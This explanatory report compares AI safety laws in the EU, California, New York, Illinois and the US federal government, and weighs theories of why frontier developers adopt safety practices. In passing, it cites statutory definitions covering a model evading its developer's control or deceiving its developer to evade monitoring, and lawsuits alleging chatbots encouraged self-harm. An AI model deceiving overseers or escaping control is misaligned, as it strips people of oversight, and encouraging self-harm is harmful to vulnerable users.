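# How jurisdiction and regulatory exposure shape the safety practice of AI developers

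## What regulatory exposure means and which rules reach which developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They handle safety very differently. Some test new models for dangerous abilities before release and publish detailed results, while others publish almost nothing. One explanation is their surroundings, since companies in San Francisco, Paris and Hangzhou are subject to different laws, sell to different customers and draw different amounts of attention from regulators, courts and the press. Another is their founders, some of whom set up their companies with safety as the stated purpose and might have behaved much the same under any government.

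Mistral does not fit the first explanation well. It is a French company, and EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, placed Mistral last.

Strict law in its home country evidently did not keep Mistral from ranking last of the nine companies the experts graded. How much that proves depends on which rules apply to Mistral, which apply to the other eight, and when each became enforceable. Much of the law applies based on where a developer's customers are, not where it has its headquarters, and some of it carried no penalties when the experts did their grading.

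### What exposure consists of

Regulatory exposure means the laws, likely laws, lawsuits, official inquiries and public scrutiny that a developer faces because of where it is based, what it sells and to whom. Likely laws count because companies spend money and effort on them before they pass, and sometimes on ones that never do. The industry strongly opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to shut a model down fully if it crossed certain risk thresholds, until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A law that a government has promised to challenge in court puts less pressure on developers than its text alone would.

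A developer's home jurisdiction is the country or state where it is based and whose authorities therefore have direct power over it. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. CSIS describes the directive more narrowly, as a block on access by people who are not US citizens. On either account, the US government acted within days and did not need an AI safety statute to do so.

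A target market is a place where a developer sells its models, and the rules of that place may bind the developer wherever its offices are. The EU's AI Act works this way, and so do two of the American state laws described below.

A developer's exposure also depends on who its customers are. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Manipulated sexual images had appeared on X in connection with Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which belongs to the same group as X. In the United States, families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves before their suicides. A developer that sells only to other companies is less likely to face such claims,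 but its customers put pressure on it through contracts and purchasing checks.

Public scrutiny is the attention of journalists, researchers, campaigners and legislators. It carries no fines of its own. Two companies with identical legal duties can differ greatly in how many people read their safety reports, and a missing report hurts a company more when people are waiting for it.

These parts of exposure can vary independently. xAI is based in the United States, where federal statutes require little of AI developers, but its chatbot has drawn a European inquiry.

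### Practice, disclosure and two kinds of document

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models: testing, safeguards, security and release decisions. Safety disclosure is what it publishes or reports to an authority about that work. A company can do careful safety work without disclosing it, or publish a good policy and not follow it.

Developers make most of their safety disclosures in two documents. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. It covers all of the company's advanced models. For instance, a framework might commit the developer to hold back any model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon until particular safeguards are in place. A system card, which some companies call a model card, covers a single model. The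 developer publishes it at release to report what the tests found and which safeguards it added. An outsider can compare the promises in the framework with the results in the system card, but the company writes both documents.

Outside assessments rely heavily on disclosure. The panel behind the AI Safety Index used model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a company survey that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The benchmarks measure the models directly, but much of the other evidence is limited to what a company chooses to reveal. A developer that tests thoroughly without disclosing it would therefore look similar to one that does not test. A low grade may reflect poor practice, secrecy or both.

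### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization, Greece's copyright authority. A separate part of the Act deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on. Article 2 applies these rules to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, even if they have no office in Europe.

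The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers must also draw up technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and falls outside the most advanced class. Heavier duties apply to that class, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the European Commission may also designate smaller models. According to the Commission's guidance, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing a model of this class, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

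The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code that providers can use to show they meet these duties. A company that declines to sign still has the duties and must show compliance in some other way. The Code's safety chapter calls for a written framework, risk assessments, mitigations, and incident reports, with reporting deadlines that depend on the incident's severity. Its list of risks is broader than the American ones because it includes large-scale manipulation of the public and violations of rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission reports that most of the providers concerned have signed.

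Providers publish only part of what they write. They publish the training summary, and CSIS counts a published framework, often redacted or shortened, among the features common to the Code and the American state laws. The fuller documentation and the reports on individual models are for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models. The legal site Lawfare's explainer *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating enforcement powers, beginning with requests for documents and information. A provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined at that stage.

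The Office's stronger powers include obtaining access to a model to evaluate it and demanding corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for providers with turnover above €500 million. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and no American state law allows a penalty close to that for a single violation.

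Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The tone seems to have changed little since then. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, a Commission official spoke of keeping up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

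The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities supervise other AI systems within their borders. Mistral therefore answers for its models to the same office in Brussels as OpenAI or Google does, under the same provisions and the same ceiling on fines. Because Mistral is based in France, the office has easier access to its staff and premises, but the rules it applies are no stricter.

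### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced by the legislative tracker GovBuddy in *SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold is ten times higher than the European presumption, so a model can fall under the EU's heavier duties without being covered by California's.

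SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines closely. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
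- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm to one user of a chatbot falls outside the act, however grave it is, and reaches the developer through lawsuits if at all.

Large frontier developers must publish a framework covering ten listed topics, including how they set risk thresholds, decide whether to deploy a model, secure its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) and manage risks from using it inside the company. They must review the framework every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which can go in a system card. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much shorter report, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended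 uses.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public sees neither them nor the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the same office about every three months. The public will instead get an anonymised annual digest, with the first due by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53*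 (2026).

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only large frontier developers are liable. A company that crosses the compute threshold with revenues of $400 million has to publish its short report and disclose incidents, but faces no civil penalty under that chapter if it does neither.

California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for, among other things, failing to comply with their own frameworks. This newly gives a company's promises legal force, which lets a disclosure law affect what the company does. But the company still decides what to promise. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and sets no minimum for any of them, so a lax threshold is as lawful as a strict one. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days. The legislature noted in the act that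 the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and gave uneven reporting as its reason for making them compulsory. The fact that a leading company has a framework is therefore poor evidence that the law caused it to adopt one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The act's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and framework duties now largely match California's, but it omits California's protections for whistleblowers.

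New York's amended law, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds more supervision. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having reasonable grounds to believe so. Before a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement identifying itself and its owners. It must also pay a share of the costs of the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for a missing statement. The office will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which should publicly settle some of the questions about which developers count as large.

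Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It copies most of the California and New York laws, including New York's 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties, and is the first American law to require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year begin on 1 January 2028. California's legislators had added an outside-evaluation requirement to their bill in July 2025 but dropped it from the final version, and New York's removed their audit requirement after fierce opposition.

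The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The auditor will therefore check whether the developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework is any good.

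The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois can in effect set rules for the whole country, because developers of advanced models will deploy them in those states anyway. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Those legislators have a law to promote, but a developer would still lose a great deal of business by avoiding even one of the states, and the laws are similar enough that one compliance programme will meet nearly all their requirements.

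### The federal government

No federal statute gives American developers comparable safety duties, and the Trump administration has spent much of its effort trying to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws are "onerous". The order directs federal agencies and places no duty on developers. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override state laws. The state laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts, though SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

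The administration's position softened at one point. In April 2026 Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and White House officials began to discuss requiring companies to prove such models safe before release. The order issued in June instead set up a voluntary process under which companies may give the government access to their models before launch. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

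Under these measures, American developers can decline federal requests, but they could also receive an abrupt order like the one Anthropic received in June.

### Which developers fall under which rules

The table shows whether and how these rules reach the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. "Residence" means that a rule reaches the developer in its home jurisdiction, and "sales" means that the rule applies because the developer offers models in that market. The state laws apply only above their thresholds. They are most likely to cover the five American or American-owned developers, while Mistral and the Chinese companies may fall below one threshold or both.

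| Developer | Home | EU AI Act (Code of Practice optional) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US (California) | Sales | Residence | Sales | Voluntary: testing agreement |
| OpenAI | US (California) | Sales | Residence | Sales | Voluntary: testing agreement |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a parent in California | Sales | Residence, through the parent | Sales | Voluntary: testing agreement |
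| Meta | US (California) | Sales | Residence | Sales | Voluntary: early-access framework of June 2026 |
| xAI | US (California) | Sales | Residence | Sales | Voluntary: testing agreement |
| Mistral | France | Residence | Sales, if over the thresholds | Sales, if over the thresholds | None |
| Alibaba | China | Sales | Sales, if over the compute threshold | Sales, if over the compute threshold | None |
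| DeepSeek | China | Sales | Sales, if over the thresholds | Sales, if over the thresholds | None |
| Z.ai | China | Sales | Sales, if over the thresholds | Sales, if over the thresholds | None |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. The New York and Illinois laws cover models that someone develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state. SB 53 has no clause on territorial scope, so its reach over a developer in Paris or Hangzhou can only be inferred from its general wording. All three statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which seems to include posting a model's weights for download. Mistral and the Chinese developers release many of their models that way. It is harder to say whether a state attorney general could collect a penalty from a company with no American offices or assets, and this is where the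 difference between a home jurisdiction and a target market matters in practice.

In China, a developer must register a generative AI service with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering the service to the public. The assessment is largely about the content the service produces, and the results go to the regulator. These rules apply to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai because they are based in China.

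Mistral has fewer legal duties than its reputation as the European company on the list suggests. The AI Act binds all nine developers wherever they offer their models in the EU, and the Californian companies also have a growing number of state duties, which may not apply to Mistral because it may be too small. The five American or American-owned developers have almost identical entries in these rows, but the panel's grades for them ranged from the top of the index to a failing mark for xAI. Differences in the written rules cannot explain that spread, though differences in customers and scrutiny might.

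Timing weakens the Mistral puzzle further. The index took in evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, SB 53 and its penalties had been in force for five months. Europe's duties had applied for ten months, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting them, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Mistral's last place therefore shows how one European company behaved under European duties without European penalties. Testing it under both will require an index with evidence from after August 2026.

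## The view that regulation and scrutiny drive safety practice

On this view, a developer adopts safety measures mainly because a regulator, a court or a customer requires them, or may soon. The view has to include pressures other than statutes, because written rules alone cannot explain the American developers' grades in the AI Safety Index.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames weak safety on a lack of regulation. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes him calling AI the only American industry that makes powerful technology and is "less regulated than sandwiches", since a sandwich shop needs a health inspection before its first sale. Tegmark wants an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines, so that companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. He said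 this in December 2025, a few weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Neither that law nor the later ones in New York and Illinois requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release, so his main complaint still applies.

He told Kulp that competition gives companies an incentive to "rush out new products before the competitor does", "even if they have the best intentions". Suppose two developers would both like three more months of testing. If only one takes the time, it loses customers to the other, so both release early, although each would have preferred that both wait. If a law binds both, neither loses customers to the other by waiting. If this is right, a founder's sincere concern for safety achieves little on its own, because a company that acts on it alone loses sales. The remedy depends on the law covering every serious rival.

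Tegmark is an advocate whose institute both publishes the index and campaigns for regulation. In the institute's announcement of its December 2025 index, he complains that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards" (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The lobbying is some evidence for his view, since companies have little reason to fight rules that would change nothing they do, though they might also fight a rule that only added paperwork.

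He also thinks scrutiny has some effect without any law behind it. Four of the five American developers answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition, and he credits Google with becoming more open about its whistleblower policy. The fifth, Meta, answered for the July 2026 edition, but by then xAI had stopped. The pressure is weak, because answering a questionnaire takes little effort and a company can stop at any time.

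Outsiders have stronger ways to influence developers' safety practices than surveys. They can impose a legal duty, make one market's standard the cheapest to follow in all markets, sue, stop buying, or threaten a law that companies would pay to avoid.

### Direct legal duty

In the simplest mechanism, a legislature requires certain companies to do something, such as publish a safety framework, and gives an authority the power to check compliance and punish breaches. Each company then weighs the burden of complying against the expected losses from a breach, which are roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, plus the damage to its reputation.

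The fines in the American laws give companies little reason to comply. Given SB 53's cap and revenue threshold, the fine for a single violation can be no more than 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue, while the EU's ceiling is at least fifteen times that share. Anyone who thinks the Californian law works anyway has to rely on the other consequences of a breach. A public suit by the state's attorney general would worry business customers and investors and give private plaintiffs something to cite.

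A legal duty also most directly affects what the law specifies. A duty to publish test results will get results published, but it will lead to better tests only if the law sets a standard for them or the company would be embarrassed to publish poor ones.

### One standard for all markets

A law can change how companies behave outside its jurisdiction. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe through the choices of companies and foreign governments. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, extended her work to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies offer EU-compliant products outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, produced both.

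The *de facto* effect depends on several conditions. The EU market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave, and those companies must also sell elsewhere. EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules on at least some point, or companies would have no stricter practice to extend abroad. The EU also needs the expertise to write rules that it can enforce and companies can follow. Buyers abroad may then treat compliance as a sign of quality. Demand must be fairly inelastic, meaning customers keep buying even if the compliant product costs more or does less.

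The last condition concerns the cost of keeping two versions. Once a company has built a compliant product for Europe, it can sell that product everywhere or build a second, non-compliant one for the rest of the world. It sells one version everywhere when the extra cost of the second is greater than what it would lose by selling the compliant version to customers whose governments do not demand it. That extra cost is high when the two versions must diverge early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", because the company then has to maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

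For frontier models, this reasoning applies differently to the model and to the product built around it. A developer trains a model once and can test it for dangerous abilities once, before selling it anywhere. If it has already run a biological-weapons test for the European regulator, it would save almost nothing by offering an untested version in Brazil. But it can set filters, age checks and launch dates country by country at modest cost. European rules on testing a model should therefore affect practice outside Europe more than European rules on how a chatbot treats its users.

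In August 2022, when the proposed Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung said only that these "may also experience a de facto effect", since developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. They expected the effect mainly in "high-risk" uses, which they estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Among these, they thought it more likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers than for credit scoring, whose markets are more regional. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so their most confident prediction remains untested.

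Outside scrutiny, as well as cost, can lead companies to keep one standard. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would label AI-generated content everywhere once Europe required it, because removing the labels elsewhere could look dishonest. Christmann (2004), in *Multinational companies and the natural environment*, surveyed the chemical industry and found that multinational companies standardised different parts of their environmental policy worldwide in response to pressure from different outside groups.

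The theory also explains why some rules don't change products outside the jurisdiction that adopts them. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that Chinese rules would change products elsewhere, because many companies already make separate products for the Chinese market and have therefore already paid the cost of differentiating them.

### Lawsuits and lost customers

People can sue AI developers over injuries even without an AI statute. A plaintiff can argue that the company failed to take reasonable care and point to precautions its rivals took, so each developer that adopts a safeguard makes it a little riskier for the others to go without it. The families suing OpenAI and Google over suicides may also obtain internal documents, and a jury could award them more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

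Customers can act sooner, because a business buyer can write a requirement into a contract, check whether the supplier meets it, and leave if it does not. Much of the evidence comes from environmental practice in countries with weak rules. Exporters there face little pressure from their own governments, so any extra care they take is more likely to be a response to their buyers. The political scientist David Vogel described an earlier version of this idea, the "California effect", which he illustrated with German carmakers that had to meet California's strict environmental standards to keep selling there.

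Christmann and Taylor (2001), in *Globalization and the Environment*, used survey data from firms in China to test whether ties to the world economy led firms to regulate their own environmental performance. Firms regulated themselves more when a multinational company owned them, when they had multinational customers, and when they exported to developed countries. For firms with these ties, the result pointed against the argument by critics of globalisation that it moves polluting industries to countries with weak rules.

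Zeng and Eastin (2011) ran a similar survey and reported it in more detail in *Greening China*. In June 2008 a private survey company sent questionnaires to senior executives in China's coastal provinces, and 50 firms in industries from consumer electronics to mining answered. The executives reported what share of their firm's sales went to Europe, Japan, North America, and Australia or New Zealand. They also said whether the firm held ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, or a similar one, and rated its compliance with environmental law from 1 to 10.

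Exports to developed countries had a correlation of 0.46 with ISO 14001 certification and 0.55 with a combined score for all three measures. Sales to developed-country companies inside China had lower but still significant correlations, 0.35 and 0.42 respectively. Foreign ownership had a correlation of only 0.09 with certification, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

Of the 19 executives at foreign-owned firms, 14 called environmental protection much more important than economic development, compared with 6 of the 31 at domestic firms. In this small sample, executives' opinions were associated with who owned the firm, while having the certificate was associated with who bought the firm's goods. Someone who thinks outsiders drive firms' conduct would expect roughly this pattern.

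The survey is limited because the firms reported on themselves, and the combined score consists mostly of executives' own ratings of their compliance. Good management might also explain the correlation, since well-run firms may be more likely both to win foreign customers and to collect certificates. Zeng and Eastin found the same links after adjusting for firm size, age, profits and assets, but they call those results preliminary.

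Studies of whole countries help separate the influence of foreign buyers from the competence of firms that export. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if their country's main export markets had adopted it. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* covers Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme, in 195 countries from 1985 to 2017. A country was more likely to join if it exported chemicals to countries that had already joined, but the total volume of its chemical trade made no difference. If exporting were only a sign of competent firms, exports to any country should have had the same effect.

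Zeng and Eastin also studied a company with a poor record because they thought improvement was unlikely in such a company. Asia Pulp & Paper, originally based in Indonesia, had a reputation for illegal environmental destruction there and was accused of illegal logging in southern China. In interviews, company executives and independent researchers said its Chinese arm gradually introduced cleaner policies and technology when media exposure and campaigners' criticism threatened its access to important markets in developed countries.

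Buyers have to check that certified firms actually comply. Christmann and Taylor's survey *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2005) found that certified Chinese firms chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences and monitoring, the sanctions they expected from those customers, and their own capabilities. A bank that buys access to an AI model can ask for audits much as a foreign importer can, but someone using a free chatbot has to rely on journalists, researchers and courts to check.

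### Pre-emptive self-regulation

Companies sometimes adopt safety measures before anyone requires them to. This may reflect conviction, but it may also be pre-emptive self-regulation, meant to make a stricter law less likely or cheaper to meet.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model citizens who want less pollution but must pay to organise, lobby and campaign for a law. Citizens do this only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Firms can therefore prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that it is no longer worth the cost.

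Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 30. They would campaign and end up 20 better off. If firms instead cleaned up voluntarily by an amount worth 25 to the citizens, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the citizens would not campaign. They would be 25 better off instead of 20, and the firms would avoid the strict law. This resembles economists' usual account of how firms deter rivals from entering a market, except that the firms deter opponents by leaving them better off instead of by making entry unprofitable.

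Maxwell and colleagues studied American firms' releases of toxic chemicals. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy. Firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. This is stronger evidence about conduct than a certificate would be, because it concerns what firms emitted. The proxy is less reliable, because more conservationists in an area may also mean more neighbours who complain and more workers who object, and firms might respond to them without considering regulation. They would still be responding to outside pressure, but not trying to pre-empt regulation.

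Another example with invented numbers shows the firm's side of the bargain. A law would cost a developer 100 and has a 60 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 60. Visible safety measures costing 20 would cut that chance to 20 percent. The developer's total expected cost, including the measures, would then be 40, so it adopts them. If the law had only a 10 percent chance of passing to begin with, its expected cost would be 10, and the developer would not spend 20 on the measures even if they removed the threat completely.

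Suppose that five developers must all act to get the full cut of 40 percentage points, and each contributes 8 points. A developer acting alone pays 20 to save 8. The table gives a single developer's cost in each case.

| Invented case | Spent on measures | Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law likely, nobody acts | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Law likely, one developer's measures are enough | 20 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
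| Law unlikely, nobody acts | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Law unlikely, measures remove the threat completely | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Five needed, one acts alone | 20 | 52% | 52 | 72 |
| Five needed, all act | 20 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| Five needed, the other four act and this one does not | 0 | 28% | 28 | 28 |

Each of the five companies faces a cost of 40 if they all act and 60 if none does, but none acts without coordination. Even with an agreement, each would prefer to let the other four act, which would reduce its own cost to 28. The agreement therefore needs some way to expose or punish a company that drops out, such as a public list of signatories.

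In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The experiments do not show that companies adopt such programmes in order to reduce the demand for regulation.

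Safety measures can also lower a developer's expected costs without making a law less likely. Suppose the chance of a law stays at 60 percent, but legislators copy the companies' existing practice and the law costs the developer 30 instead of 100. The expected total is 20 for the measures plus 18 for the law, or 38, compared with 60 without the measures. SB 53, which made existing frameworks compulsory, is consistent with this explanation. It is equally consistent with developers having written their frameworks out of concern for safety and legislators having found them useful.

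### What the view predicts about AI developers

If outside pressure drives safety practice, a safety-branded developer, one that says it was founded for the sake of safety, should do no more than a rival with the same laws, customers and public attention. Defenders of this view have to show that the American developers' customers and critics differ enough to explain the gap in the developers' grades.

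The view can also be tested by timing. If it is right, developers should adopt safety measures as a law becomes more likely and weaken them as it becomes less likely. In the invented example, measures that save 20 when the law is 60 percent likely waste at least 10 when it is only 10 percent likely. Zeng and Eastin similarly suspected that the exporters they studied might change their environmental practices if patterns of trade and investment changed.

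On this view, developers would also focus their safety work on what outsiders examine. Those in China would test most for the content that their regulator assesses. Makers of consumer chatbots would concentrate on the harms that lead to lawsuits, and companies that sell mainly to businesses would concentrate on whatever their buyers audit. Dangers that have not yet led to a lawsuit, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would get little attention beyond what current or likely laws require. Work that a developer does once for each model would reach every market, but developers would often use safeguards that can be switched on by country only where the law requires them.

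The strongest evidence against this view would be a developer that kept paying for an expensive precaution that no law required, no customer had asked for and no outsider could see. Such a precaution is hard to find because it is hidden. Outsiders would usually learn of it only from a leak, a former employee or the company itself, and a company that publicises the precaution begins to gain from it.

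## The rival views: firms decide for themselves, or pressure changes only documents

Those who doubt that outside pressure explains safety practice disagree about why. Some think a company's leaders and mission determine how careful it is, and that legislators later write into law what the best companies already do. Others agree that companies respond to pressure, but expect them to respond mostly by producing documents, with little effect on their models or release dates.

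### Leaders and mission decide

The evidence that companies choose for themselves is mostly about disclosure, because outsiders can count it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals the energy used in training or publishes the results of risk tests when it releases a model. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

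Wan and colleagues can explain why most scores are low. A developer facing copyright lawsuits has a reason to hide what it trained on, and one that sees computing power as its competitive edge has a reason to hide how much it used. But most of the industry faces those incentives, and the companies still behaved very differently. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about the resources that go into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues infer that "organizational choice is a core factor" in this kind of disclosure. They go further on what companies reveal about the use of their models after release, where they think choice matters more than structural constraints.

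Changes over time also suggest that firms decide for themselves. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. The 2025 edition used many new indicators, but it applied them to both companies. Both are American, so a change in US law is unlikely to explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

Choice may not explain all of this, because the companies' circumstances differ in ways other than nationality. The four developers that sell only to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers take on some of a model's risks and so want to know more about it. Such customer pressure would account for part of the gap between IBM and Meta. Wan and colleagues also found that the five members they scored from the Frontier Model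 Forum, an industry safety body, all ranked in the middle. They guess that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an excellent one, which also explains the scores by incentives.

Also, the index measures transparency, not safety practice. Companies that filled in their own reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers had to assess from public sources, so some of the spread reflects companies' choices about whether to answer a long questionnaire rather than their choices about testing.

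Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos model is a better example of a firm deciding for itself. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently for commercial or strategic reasons. If so, the outcome depended on who was running the company that first developed such a model. CSIS uses the case to argue for a binding law because it thinks the decision rested on goodwill.

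Leaders' public statements are a much weaker guide. According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk publicly supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed it. Musk's company xAI nevertheless ties with Midjourney for the lowest score in the transparency index. If leadership does decide a firm's safety practice, it must do so through what leaders spend time and money on.

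### Legislators write down what leading companies do

If companies set their own standards, safety laws may simply record them, and SB 53 can be read this way. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frontier safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". Anthropic wrote in its letter of support, printed in a September 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly's privacy committee, that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed.

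CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in May 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most burdensome bills failed, while the modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

California tried both kinds. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required an outside auditor. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model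 covered, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Anthropic also objected to parts of SB 1047, but it helped shape the final version and its chief executive gave it cautious support. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" and did not say that developers could be left to themselves. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used somewhere risky. He then appointed a group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

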